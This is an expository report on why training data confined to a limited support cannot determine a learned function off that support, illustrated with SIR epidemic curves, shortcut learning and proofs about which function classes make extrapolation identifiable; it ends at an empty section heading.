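# Why training data on a limited support cannot determine the intended function

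## What it means for data to determine a function

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives pairs of inputs and correct outputs, searches for a function that reproduces them, and applies that function to new inputs. The question of whether examples are enough to determine the right function is older than machine learning. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, traces it in economics to Philip Wright, who pointed out in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve. For a learned function, the problem arises on inputs unlike any of the examples, because two functions can agree on every input used in training and testing and still give different outputs elsewhere.

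### Two outbreaks with the same beginning

An epidemic shows the difficulty with very little mathematics. The SIR model, a standard description of how an infection spreads, divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed people, in proportions S, I and R. Removed people have recovered with immunity or died. With a transmission rate β and a recovery rate γ, the model is

dS/dt = −βSI,  dI/dt = βSI − γI,  dR/dt = γI.

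At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the middle equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − γ. *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections* (2020) points out that early counts therefore give the difference between the two rates, while the later course of the epidemic depends on their ratio.

An outbreak with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.3 per day, in which people stay infectious for a little over three days on average, grows at the same rate as one with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, in which they stay infectious for ten. Both grow at 0.2 per day, so infections double every three and a half days. If one person in a million carries the infection at the start, roughly 400 in a million carry it on day 30 in either outbreak, and the two figures differ by less than one person per million.

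Their peaks differ greatly in size. The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number R₀, the number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. The number of infected people peaks when S falls to 1/R₀. In *The SIR model of an epidemic*, Faris (2021) derives the proportion infected at the peak, which is 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀ for an outbreak that starts small. The outbreak with short infections has R₀ = 5/3 and peaks at about 9% of the population. The one with long infections has R₀ = 3 and peaks at 30%. A hospital planner with a month of excellent data would not know which peak to prepare for.

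Epidemiologists knew of this problem well before machine-learning researchers used it as an example. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) shows that a growth rate of 1/28 per day is compatible with an R₀ of 1.5, 2 or 2.5, depending on how long people stay infectious. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues illustrate the problem with an SIR model, as this report does. They write the recovery rate as 1/D, where D is the average duration of an infection, and early data determine only β − 1/D.

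Surveillance usually records new cases rather than people currently infected, which adds another unknown, the number of people infected at the outset. The height of the early curve of new cases depends on β multiplied by that number, as *Fractional Order or False Memory* (2026) notes for a wider family of SIR models. Information of another kind does help. *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1 wave in England* explains that population counts readily yield the growth rate, but the time between one infection and the next generally has to come from data on individuals, often within households. If a clinician knows that patients stay infectious for ten days, then γ = 0.1, and the growth rate gives β = 0.3. This outside fact selects one curve from the many that fit the same case counts.

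### The terms

As a learning problem, the epidemic has the day as its **input** and the proportion infected as its **output**. A **predictor** is the function that training returns, here a curve over days. The **function class** is the set of functions from which training selects the predictor, or the set assumed to contain the true rule, such as all SIR curves, one for each pair of rates. A **loss** measures how bad a prediction f(x) is when the true output is y, for instance by the squared difference between them. The **training distribution** P is the probability distribution that generates the examples, and the **expected risk** of a predictor is its average loss over that distribution, E[loss(f(X), Y)]. Nobody can compute the expected risk exactly from finitely many examples, so practitioners estimate it by **held-out validation**, measuring the average loss on examples drawn from the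 same distribution but not used in fitting.

The **support** is the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce. Formally, it is the smallest closed set with probability one, or equivalently the set of points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. For a month of case counts, the support is days 0 to 30, so day 60 lies outside it. Held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so they also lie on the support. Two predictors that agree everywhere on the support therefore have the same expected risk and score the same on every held-out set. Such predictors are **observationally equivalent**. The term also covers predictors that match on the support within a stated tolerance, as the two outbreaks do.

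**Extrapolation** here means prediction off the support, as in Pfister and Bühlmann's *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024). Ordinary statistics defines the average output for a given input only where the training distribution puts inputs. Pfister and Bühlmann therefore begin with a rule that assigns a distribution of outputs to every input of interest, and then ask which part of it the data determine. The same assumption applies below, so the **intended function**, the input-output rule that the designer wants, has a value at every input of interest, on the support and off it. This is hardly controversial for an epidemic, since day 60 will come and have an actual outcome, but for a classifier it depends on what people want from it.

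**Inductive bias** is whatever, other than the data, makes a learning method prefer one fitting function to another. Suppose an analyst fits an exponential to the thirty days of counts instead of an SIR curve. The exponential fits just as well, but it has no peak and would have the entire population infected by day 70. The analyst needs knowledge of how epidemics work to rule it out, because the thirty days of counts contain no evidence against it.

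### More data and different data

A predictor can be wrong because the sample is small. This is estimation error, and more data reduces it. For example, the typical error of an average of n noisy measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so taking a hundred times as many measurements cuts it to a tenth. A predictor can also be wrong because its target is not identifiable. A quantity is **identifiable** if the distribution of the data, which we could learn from unlimited data, determines it uniquely when combined with the stated assumptions. Lewbel puts identification logically before estimation because a quantity that is not identifiable has no consistent estimator, meaning a procedure whose estimates converge to the true value as the sample grows.

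His simplest example shows when data determine a function. Let Y = θX + e, where e is noise that averages to zero and is uncorrelated with X. Then θ = E(XY)/E(X²), provided that E(X²) is not zero. If X equals 0 in every observation, E(X²) is zero and Y is pure noise, so ten billion observations give no more information about the slope θ than ten do. The support is then the single point 0, and θ affects the output only at other inputs. If X sometimes equals 1, the data do determine θ. Because the model assumes a straight line, θ also gives the average output at X = 1,000, which nobody has observed.

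Assumptions enter the formal definition too. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, quote Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's version: a quantity Q is identifiable, given assumptions A, if any two models M₁ and M₂ that satisfy A and imply the same distribution of observable data also agree on Q. In symbols, P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂). One pair of models that violates this condition is enough to refute identifiability. Such a pair is easy to build for the value of a function at a point off the support if nothing is assumed about the function, as the next section proves. Data and assumptions may also narrow a quantity to a range, in which case it is **partially identified**. In the epidemic, R₀ equals 1 + 0.2D, so knowing only that infections last between three and ten days narrows R₀ to between 1.6 and 3.

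The epidemic is a milder case than the one in the rest of these sections, because exact, noise-free observations would determine both rates, even before the peak. *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (Melikechi, Young and colleagues, 2021) explains that the falling number of susceptible people bends the curve slightly away from an exponential. In the example above, that bend is the difference of less than one person per million on day 30, while chance alone moves a count of 400 by about 20. Melikechi and colleagues simulated an outbreak in a population of ten million with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, added noise to the daily counts, and fitted the model up to about the peak of infections, a thousand times. The estimated pairs lay close to a line on which β − γ hardly changed, but the estimates of R₀, whose true value was 3, ranged from 1.88 to 5.01.

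Maclaren and Nicholson call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely, and estimable if it is also stable, meaning that a small change in that distribution changes the quantity only a little. The SIR rates are identifiable, but early in an outbreak they have almost no stability. Waiting for more data partly solves this. According to *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, the plausible parameter values quickly gather around the right growth rate, but the recovery rate becomes clear only gradually, once infections are declining. Without assumptions about the function, its values off the support are not even identifiable, and more precision on the observed inputs would not change that.

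### The support is not the convex hull

Machine-learning papers often use "extrapolation" in another sense. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, say that a model interpolates when a new input falls inside the hull of the training sample and extrapolates when it does not. They cite a theorem that, for points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, the chance that a new point lands in the hull of N earlier ones goes to zero as d grows unless N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d. At d = 100 that threshold is about eleven trillion. They found a similar pattern in real images. When they used 30 of the 512 numbers by which a trained image network represents a picture, only 1% of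 the test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, lay inside the hull of a million training images. With 10 numbers, 90% did. They conclude that deployed models are always extrapolating and that this need not hurt their performance.

A point can lie outside the hull of the sample and still be in the support. Otherwise, the non-uniqueness off the support would affect almost every prediction that a network makes, and its good test scores would be hard to explain. In the theorem, the new point comes from the same ball as the sample, and that ball is the support, so the new point is always in the support, however rarely it falls inside the hull. An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives a starker case, in which points come from the surface of a sphere and each one lies outside the hull of all the others with probability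 one, though all of them are in the support. A point can also be inside the hull but outside the support. A large enough sample surrounds the centre of that sphere, but the distribution never produces it. Hulls of real data can likewise contain many empty regions, especially when the variables are correlated, according to *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022).

Whether a point lies inside the hull also depends on how the inputs are represented. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) takes two training points on a line and the test points between them, all inside the hull. When he describes each point by the responses of two artificial neurons with bell-shaped response curves, every test point falls outside the hull. This re-encoding is continuous and reversible, so it doesn't change which points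 are in the support. In his experiments on small image classifiers, eight or even four numbers could summarise the activity of a 128-unit layer without loss of accuracy, and most test images were back inside the hull in that compressed space. Closeness to the training examples predicted accuracy better than hull membership did, which fits the view of Balestriero and colleagues that the hull is a poor guide to performance.

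Prediction on the support can still be hard. In high dimension, the nearest training example may be far from a test point even with the largest sample anyone could collect, so a network relies on its inductive bias there too. But held-out validation can check the network's predictions on the support, which it cannot do off the support.

### Rivals that fit as well, and rivals that fit better

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. Shape, position or the number of white pixels could each be used to solve this task, so testing on held-out pictures with the same layout cannot show which rule the network learned. People classify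 by shape, but the network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted category.

Here the intended function fits the data as well as its rivals do, which is the case under study. Suppose instead that one drawing in twenty is smudged beyond recognition. The shape rule must guess on those and scores about 97.5%, while the position rule still scores 100%. The wrong rule now does better on held-out data too, and more data only strengthens the evidence for it. This is a different problem, because the data do determine a function, but not the one the designer wanted. Something close to this can happen with medical images. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token visible on the scan, and exploited the differing rates of pneumonia between hospitals. When the lungs alone leave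 the diagnosis uncertain, the token improves the prediction. The remedy in such cases is to change the training distribution or the measure of success, because the learning method has done what the designer asked of it.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in the journal version of the 2020 paper, distinguish this structural mismatch from **underspecification**. They define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor, and call it underspecified when it "can return many distinct predictors with equivalently strong test performance". In their experiments, they retrain one system with different random seeds and compare the results. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes this problem as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. The observation that many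 models can fit the same data equally well has an older name, the Rashomon effect, which *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) credits to the statistician Leo Breiman in 2001.

Underspecification is a property of a training procedure, whereas identifiability depends on the data and assumptions, so training can give consistent results even when the data don't identify the function. If the star-and-moon network learned to use position in every run, retraining it with new seeds would show no disagreement, even though a rule based on shape would fit the pictures just as well.

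## Proof that data on a limited support cannot single out one function

Perfect counts would tell the two outbreaks apart. The proof below deals with functions that do not differ at all on the support.

### A change that no sample registers

Let P be the training distribution, S its support and f the intended function. Each example has an input X drawn from P and an output Y equal to f(X) plus random noise. The noise may be zero, and its distribution may depend on X. Let g be any function that equals f everywhere on S but differs from it somewhere outside S. The theorem is that a sample of any size has the same distribution whether the true function is f or g.

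Suppose two laboratories collect data with the same inputs and the same noise, but the true function is f in one and g in the other. The support S has probability one, so the first input X lies in S with probability one. There f(X) = g(X), and adding the same noise gives the same Y, so both laboratories record the same first example. The same holds for every later example. Each pair of examples differs with probability zero, and a countable union of events of probability zero also has probability zero. So with probability one the two laboratories record identical data, even if they collect infinitely many examples.

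Because the laboratories' notebooks are identical, the same analysis gives identical results. A training algorithm that receives the same examples and random seed returns the same predictor with the same training loss. The validation scores also match, however many models the laboratories compare. Only an example outside the support could distinguish f from g.

Since g may take any value at an input x₀ off the support, every value of f(x₀) is consistent with the data, so f(x₀) is not identifiable, even partially.

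A learner may still get x₀ right. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the inputs are the positive integers and the true function is either zero everywhere or zero except at one integer, where it equals 1. A learner that returns the all-zero function until it sees a 1 is right from the start if the all-zero function is true. Yet after it has seen the first n integers, infinitely many other functions still fit the data, one for each later integer at which the 1 might be. The learner succeeds because of the order in which it prefers the candidate functions, and that order is an inductive bias.

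### Smooth functions

It is natural to suspect that g must be a strange function, with a jump at the edge of the support. It can be as smooth as f. The support is a closed set, so any point x₀ outside it has some ball around it, of radius r, that does not touch S. Inside that ball define

b(x) = exp(1 − 1/(1 − |x − x₀|²/r²)),

and let b(x) = 0 everywhere else. This bump equals 1 at x₀ and falls to 0 at the edge of the ball, where all its derivatives are 0 too, so it joins the flat part without a kink. The function g = f + D·b agrees with f on the whole support, differs from it by D at x₀, and has as many derivatives as f has.

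For the thirty days of case counts, adding a bump of height 0.05 and radius 20 at day 60 gives a curve with the same first month and an extra wave between days 40 and 80. The extra wave would not look suspiciously steep, because the bump climbs by at most about half a percentage point of the population per day, whereas the outbreak with R₀ = 3 climbs by about two points per day before its peak.

A numerical limit on how fast the function may change restricts D, because a tall bump in a small ball has to be steep. Continuity or differentiability alone does not. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) prove in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that strong assumptions about the function are necessary whenever test inputs leave the training support.

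### The cost of choosing

Suppose the predictor outputs p at x₀, where f(x₀) = a and g(x₀) = a + D. The distances from p to these two values add up to at least D, so one of them is at least D/2, and the squared error is at least D²/4 for one of the two functions. If p varies with the sample or the random seed, the same bound holds for the expected squared error, because p has the same distribution under f and under g, and (p − a)² + (p − a − D)² is at least D²/2 for every p. Predicting the midpoint achieves this bound, so it minimizes the worst-case error. Without further assumptions, D can be arbitrarily large, so the worst-case error is unbounded. For example, a hospital planner who must name one figure for a peak of either 9% or 30% minimizes the worst-case error by choosing 19.5%, which is 10.5 points off in both cases.

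Suppose there are two classes, so the predictor must output 0 or 1, and let f(x₀) = 0 and g(x₀) = 1. Let q be the probability that the trained predictor outputs 1 at x₀, which is the same whether f or g is the true function. The probability of error at x₀ is q if f is true and 1 − q if g is true, so the larger of the two is at least 1/2. Tossing a fair coin gives an error probability of 1/2 in both cases, so no method has a lower worst-case error.

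Yang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for very small function classes. They consider an infinite list of inputs, each of which has positive probability under the test distribution. For any class of three or more two-label functions, they construct a training distribution under which every learner, at every sample size, exceeds a fixed error rate on one of the functions with probability at least 1/2. Three functions are enough because, with only two labels, at least two of the three must agree on each input. Some pair must then agree on infinitely many inputs, and the training distribution produces only those. The training data can therefore fail to determine the intended function even when the support is infinite and the class contains only three functions.

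How much this matters on average depends on how often test inputs lie off the support. If a share τ of them do, the loss never exceeds M, and the predictor is perfect on the support, then its expected test loss is at most τM. For error rates M is 1, so if 2% of test inputs lie off the support, the error rate is at most 2%. Yang and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that a learner that has seen all the labels in some region has an error no greater than the probability of the unseen part. If f and g give opposite labels at every off-support input, each prediction there is wrong under exactly one of them, so the predictor's error rates under f and g add up to τ and at least one of them is τ/2 or more.

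This ceiling is not reassuring when a single mistake can be ruinous, because the loss then has no small upper bound M. Using it also requires a reliable estimate of τ, which the training data do not provide because they come from a different distribution than the test inputs.

### Candidates that agree only approximately

Exact agreement is rare in practice, and the noise usually hides small differences. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, work out how much it can hide. They take two functions whose root-mean-square difference over the training distribution is at most ε. One of them generates n independent examples with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and a test has to name which one. A test is any procedure that uses only these examples, such as keeping the function with the lower validation loss. Their Proposition 1 states that in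 the worse of the two cases the test is right with probability at most

Φ(√n·ε/2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

A test's probability of success in the worse case can't exceed its average over the two cases, so it is enough to bound the average. Fix the n inputs. The n outputs then form a single point in n-dimensional space, scattered by the noise around one of two centres, which list the two functions' values at those inputs. The best test picks the nearer centre. It fails only when the noise along the line between the centres carries the point past halfway, so it succeeds with probability Φ(d/(2σ)), where d is the distance between them. The squared distance v = d² is the sum of the squared differences between the functions at the n inputs, and its average over random inputs is at most nε². Because Φ(√v/(2σ)) is increasing and concave in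 v, its average over the inputs is at most its value at v = nε², which gives the bound Φ(ε√n/(2σ)).

Take ε = 0.001 and σ = 0.1, so that the noise is a hundred times as large as the difference. With n = 10,000 examples, √n·ε/2σ = 0.5 and the bound is about 0.69, so even the best possible test is right only about 69% of the time. The bound reaches 95% at about 108,000 examples. With n = 1,000,000 it is Φ(5), which is within one part in a million of 1, so it is no longer a meaningful limit. If the two functions really do differ by 0.001 at every input, a comparison on a million examples will almost certainly find the right one, provided the measurements have no systematic error of about the same size. If ε is exactly 0, the bound is Φ(0) = 1/2 at every sample size, so no test does better than chance, as in the exact theorem.

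These calculations assume that the analyst already has both functions and only needs to compare them. Fitting them as well is harder. In one experiment by Aguilar and colleagues, cross-validation chose the wrong family of functions in almost a fifth of trials, although the data were in principle sufficient.

Their example pairs the sine function with its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, which approximates it using powers of x. Between −π and π, the root-mean-square difference between the two is 0.0016. With a thousand examples and noise of 0.1, no test can tell them apart with more than 60% accuracy. Between π and 3π, the root-mean-square difference is about 230, although the sine stays between −1 and 1. Both functions have derivatives of every order and short formulas.

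A few observations just outside the training window can distinguish two functions as well as a great many inside it. Suppose two functions agree up to the edge of the window and then separate by one unit of output per unit of input. A companion result in the same paper shows that twelve equally spaced observations in the first half-unit beyond the edge, with the same noise of 0.1, are enough to identify the right function with probability above Φ(5), which is the highest probability that a million observations inside the window could achieve in the example above.

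### Inputs with a very small probability

The support of many distributions includes every possible input. If a camera's sensor noise is Gaussian, for example, every possible image has a positive probability density, so the theorem never applies. Yang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, full support makes a finite function class learnable. Any two functions in the class disagree on some input, every input eventually appears in the data, and because the class is finite, one sample size is enough for all of its functions.

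But telling two candidates apart can require a very large sample. Suppose that they differ only in a region with probability one in a million. The chance that 100,000 examples all miss it is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90%. When they do, the two candidates produce identical samples and the learner cannot distinguish them, as in the exact theorem. If there are two possible labels, then for at least one of the candidates as the true function, the learner's chance of error at a point in that region is at least 45%, half of the 90%. A separate validation set of 100,000 examples would most likely miss the region too. A 95% chance of drawing at least one example from it requires about three million examples.

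The same argument applies to any two candidates that disagree on a random input with probability p. A sample of n examples misses every disagreement with probability at least 1 − np, which is more than 1/2 when n is below 1/(2p). If p is one in a million, that threshold is 500,000 examples. Below the threshold, any learner fails to identify at least one of the candidates with probability at least 1/4 when that candidate is the intended function. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) proves this for whole function classes, with p as the smallest probability of disagreement between any two members.

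The objection has force if the predictor is used on the same distribution it was trained on, because the region then comes up once in a million inputs and mistakes there hardly change the average error. It loses that force when the two distributions differ. If 5% of the inputs in use come from the region, a predictor that is wrong on exactly those inputs has an error rate of 5% in use and 0.0001% on the training distribution. In practice, the sample therefore needs enough examples from the regions where the predictor will be used. The extreme case is a region with zero probability in training, for which no sample size is enough.

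### Grue and no free lunch

The best-known philosophical version of the problem is Nelson Goodman's, from 1955. *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a set of university lecture notes, describes someone who has examined a thousand emeralds and found them all green, which seems good evidence that all emeralds are green. Goodman then defines an object as "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. All thousand emeralds are also grue, so they seem to be equally good evidence that all emeralds are grue, in which case the next one will be blue.

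If the input is an emerald and its date of observation, the support is the past, and "green" and "grue" are two functions that agree on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), learning by induction requires a distinction between predicates that we may project onto new cases and those that we may not. Most people reject "grue" at once because it looks contrived, and they are surely right, but the thousand emeralds give no reason to prefer "green". The two outbreaks are harder to choose between in this way, because both curves come from the same textbook model and neither looks contrived.

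Computer scientists reached a similar conclusion by counting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, cite Tom Mitchell's 1980 report on the need for biases in learning as one source of the idea that every procedure that takes only data must have an inductive bias. In an example by Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. These data fit 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, which are split equally among the 19 possible values of f(0). One is f(x) = x, which gives 0 at x = 0. Another is f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with remainders taken after division by 19, which gives 9 at x = 0.

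Experience with other problems does not remove this limit. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this by treating each past problem as one more data point. Unless something connects the old problems to the new one, the same count applies to the next function. A preference for simple functions may well be sensible, but data alone cannot justify it.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, applied the counting argument to learning algorithms, which gave the "no free lunch" theorem. Every algorithm has the same error rate when it is measured only on inputs outside the training sample and averaged over all possible target functions. On this average, cross-validation does no better than picking the model with the worst cross-validation score.

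Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal that have three yes-or-no features, which makes eight kinds of bowl, each either tasty or not. After a learner has seen six kinds, there are four ways to label the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last, so its average error is 1/2. In contrast, Wolpert found that under squared error some algorithms have an advantage before any data arrive. That fits the calculation above, in which predicting the midpoint was the safest choice.

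Critics have concentrated on the average, which treats all labellings as equally probable. Under that assumption, an unseen bowl is equally likely to have either label however many bowls one has tasted, so nobody can learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert gives no good reason to accept this assumption. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) similarly argues that the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems occur in the world and how well the learner's bias suits them. These are good objections to the claim that all algorithms are equally good. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald still hold, without relying on an average, that for any algorithm that takes only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well.

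The reply does not affect the theorem about limited support, which assigns no probabilities to functions and does not involve the quintillions of patternless ones. The theorem requires two candidates, f and g, and a designer who cannot rule out either. The lower bounds D²/4 and 1/2 hold for that pair, however orderly the rest of the world is.

Aguilar and colleagues point out that the two results also call for different remedies. Assuming that nearby inputs have similar outputs is enough to avoid the no-free-lunch result, because a labelled example then provides information about its neighbours. This assumption does not separate the sine from its Taylor polynomial, since both satisfy it. Observations from beyond the window separate them, but leave the no-free-lunch average at 1/2 on the inputs that remain unseen. Without such observations, making the function class smaller helps only if it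 removes one of the two. A class of ten thousand functions that contains just one of them can be enough to choose between them, while a class of only the sine and the polynomial is not.

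## Proofs that a restricted class of functions determines the rest

The proof of non-uniqueness needs two functions that agree on the support and differ elsewhere. Christiansen and colleagues exclude such pairs by requiring that any two functions in a class that agree on the support also agree at every input. If a designer can name a class that meets this condition and contains the intended function, the support determines that function everywhere. The size of the class does not matter. The infinite class of straight lines meets the condition, while Yang and colleagues showed that a class of only three functions can fail it.

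### What the condition guarantees

Christiansen and colleagues allow for hidden influences. For example, if sicker patients receive larger doses of a drug, the data mix the effect of the dose with the effect of the sickness. In their model, the output Y is f(X) plus noise, and a hidden variable (here, sickness) may affect both the input X and the noise. An intervention changes how X is generated but not f or the noise. It removes the confounding if X no longer depends on the hidden variable, as when a lottery assigns the doses. It preserves the confounding if the hidden variable still affects X only as it did before, as when every doctor adds 10 mg to the usual dose.

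Their Proposition 4.4 covers any set of interventions in which at least one removes the confounding or all preserve it. If the data determine f on the support and the class meets the condition, the data also determine a predictor whose worst expected squared error over the set is arbitrarily close to the smallest possible. This holds however far the interventions move the inputs from the training distribution.

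The restriction on interventions matters even when f is linear. In one of their counterexamples, Y = βX + noise, and the hidden variable H adds H/σ to both X and Y. Since H is σ times a random quantity, this contribution is the same for every σ, and the training data do not depend on σ. If an intervention sets X = iH for some number i, the best slope for predicting Y from X becomes β + 1/(iσ). An analyst who knows β exactly still cannot work out this slope. The rest of this section therefore focuses on f itself.

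The condition is also necessary when the class is flexible enough. Proposition 4.7 considers the class of all continuous functions and interventions that reach some open region outside the support. For any predictor and any number c, some model implies exactly the observed distribution but gives the predictor a worst-case error that exceeds the best achievable by at least c. A smaller class can sometimes do without the condition, because a disagreement between two of its members doesn't affect the worst-case error if it occurs only at inputs that no intervention produces.

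### Points, ranges and nothing

Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, measure how far a class falls short of the condition. Their **extrapolation uncertainty** U(δ) is the most that two functions in the class can differ at any input within distance δ of the support, if they agree on the whole support. The condition holds exactly when U(δ) is zero for every δ. For functions of one variable, the usual assumptions compare as follows.

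| Assumption about f | Support that is enough | What the data determine elsewhere | U(δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Two points | One value | 0 |
| Polynomial of degree at most n | n + 1 points | One value | 0 |
| Analytic | An interval, however short | One value | 0 |
| Slope never above L in size | Any point | A range | 2Lδ |
| Increasing | Any point | A limit on one side | ∞ |
| Continuous | None short of the input itself | Nothing | ∞ |

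Christiansen and colleagues prove the linear case, where every function has the form γ₁ν₁(x) + … + γₖνₖ(x), with known features ν and unknown weights γ. The difference between two such functions has the same form, with weights d. Its average square over the training distribution is dᵀMd, where M = E[ν(X)ν(X)ᵀ] is the matrix of average products of the features. If the two functions agree on the support, dᵀMd is zero. When M is positive definite, this implies d = 0, so the functions are the same everywhere. M is not positive definite when one feature is redundant on the support. For example, if every training input has x₁ = x₂, then x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ agree on all the data but differ wherever x₁ ≠ x₂. Shape and position were redundant in a similar way in the star-and-moon pictures.

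Polynomials of degree at most n are a special case, with 1, x, …, xⁿ as features. The difference between two of them has at most n zeros unless it is zero everywhere, so the values at n + 1 distinct points determine the polynomial. With n points, the difference can be c(x − x₁)…(x − xₙ) for any constant c. In several variables, even infinitely many points may not be enough. The polynomial x² + y² − 1 is zero on the unit circle and −1 at its centre, so adding a multiple of it to a quadratic function can produce any value at the centre without changing the values on the circle.

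By the identity theorem, two analytic functions that agree on an interval agree on their whole domain. The domain has to be connected, since a function's values on two separate pieces can be unrelated. A function is analytic if, near each point, it equals its Taylor series, the power series built from its derivatives at that point. Sines and exponentials are analytic. The bump in the earlier proof is not, because all its derivatives are zero at its edge but it is nonzero just inside. To prove the theorem, let h be the difference between the two functions. Inside the interval every derivative of h is zero, so its Taylor series is zero, and h is zero wherever it equals that series. Repeating the argument from points near the edge of that region extends it until it covers the whole domain. *ANGLE* (2026), a method for predicting angles, relies on the theorem to extrapolate from a bounded support.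 In several variables the circle is again a counterexample, but a support that contains a small ball is enough.

Christiansen and colleagues also offer a class of functions that can take any smooth shape on the support but must continue outside it along the tangent at the nearest boundary point. This class meets the condition, and their estimation method is built on it. It is a rather odd assumption about nature, because the function has to become straight exactly where sampling happened to stop, and another month of data would move that point.

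A limit L on the slope, known as a Lipschitz bound, is often easier to defend, but it gives a range of values instead of a single one. If f = 3 at the boundary x = 1 and the slope is never steeper than 2 in either direction, then f(1.5) lies between 2 and 4. The width of this range is 2Lδ, where δ is the distance from the boundary, here 0.5. Predicting 3 is off by at most 1, while predicting one end of the range is off by 2 if the true value is at the other. Christiansen and colleagues derive a matching guarantee for interventions that remove the confounding. They show that any predictor that respects the slope limit and is right on the support has a worst-case squared error within 4δ²L² of the best possible. In this example, 4δ²L² is 4, the square of the range's width.

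Data on the far side of a gap narrow the range. If the support resumes at x = 2 with f(2) = 4, the slope limit also requires f(1.5) to be between 3 and 5, which leaves 3 to 4. If f(2) = 5 instead, the function must rise at the maximum slope across the whole gap, so f(1.5) is exactly 4.

If we know only that f is increasing, then f(1.5) is at least 3 but has no upper limit, so Shen and Meinshausen assign this class infinite uncertainty. Their method, engression, can do better with increasing functions, but only by using the way noise enters the data. Assuming that f is continuous, or even that it has derivatives of every order, puts no limit on f(1.5), as the smooth bump showed.

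### Unique but unstable

The zeros in the table depend on knowing f exactly on the support. Small errors there can become very large elsewhere. For example, a polynomial of degree at most 9 that stays between −0.001 and 0.001 on the support [−1, 1] can reach about 70 at x = 2. The extreme case is 0.001·T₉, where T₉ is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 9. Chebyshev polynomials stay between −1 and 1 on this interval, and outside it they are at least as large in absolute value as any other polynomial of the same degree that does so. Their values at x = 2 start with 1 for T₀ and 2 for T₁, and each later value is four times the previous one minus the one before that. This gives 70,226 for T₉, so 0.001·T₉ is about 70.2 at x = 2.

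Such an error is unlikely to show up in the data. The bound of Aguilar and colleagues implies that with 10,000 examples and noise of standard deviation 0.1, no test can distinguish 0.001·T₉ from the zero function with more than about 64% accuracy. The size of the error outside the interval depends heavily on the distance from it. There, the Chebyshev polynomials grow with each degree by a factor of about x + √(x² − 1), which is 3.73 at x = 2 but only 1.56 at x = 1.1, where 0.001·T₉ is 0.027.

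To limit the error, Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, recommend a least-squares polynomial whose degree M is much lower than the number of samples. Suppose f is analytic and bounded inside an ellipse in the complex plane that has its foci at −1 and 1 and crosses the real axis at 3. The error of the best polynomial approximation on the support then shrinks by a factor of 3 + √8 ≈ 5.83 with each degree. At x = 2, errors grow by a factor of 3.73 with each degree. The approximation error there is therefore about (3.73/5.83)^M, which falls as M rises, while data errors of size ε contribute about ε·3.73^M, which rises with M. A good choice of M makes the two equal, which happens when 5.83^M = 1/ε, and the total error is then about ε^0.25.

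Ignoring constant factors, data accurate to 0.001 give an error of about 0.17 at x = 2, and each further correct digit there requires about four more digits of accuracy in the data. According to *Stable soft extrapolation of entire functions* (2018), least squares with M proportional to log(1/ε) is asymptotically optimal if the number of samples grows as M².

Even this modest guarantee depends on f being bounded in the ellipse. Without some such constraint, analytic continuation, the extension of an analytic function beyond the region where it is known, has no stability. With the constraint, its condition number is still infinite, so the error in the answer can be arbitrarily many times larger than the error in the data. In the example, reducing the data error from 0.001 to 0.000001 reduces the error at x = 2 only from about 0.17 to 0.03, so the ratio of the two errors rises from about 170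 to 30,000.

### Stable extrapolation in many variables

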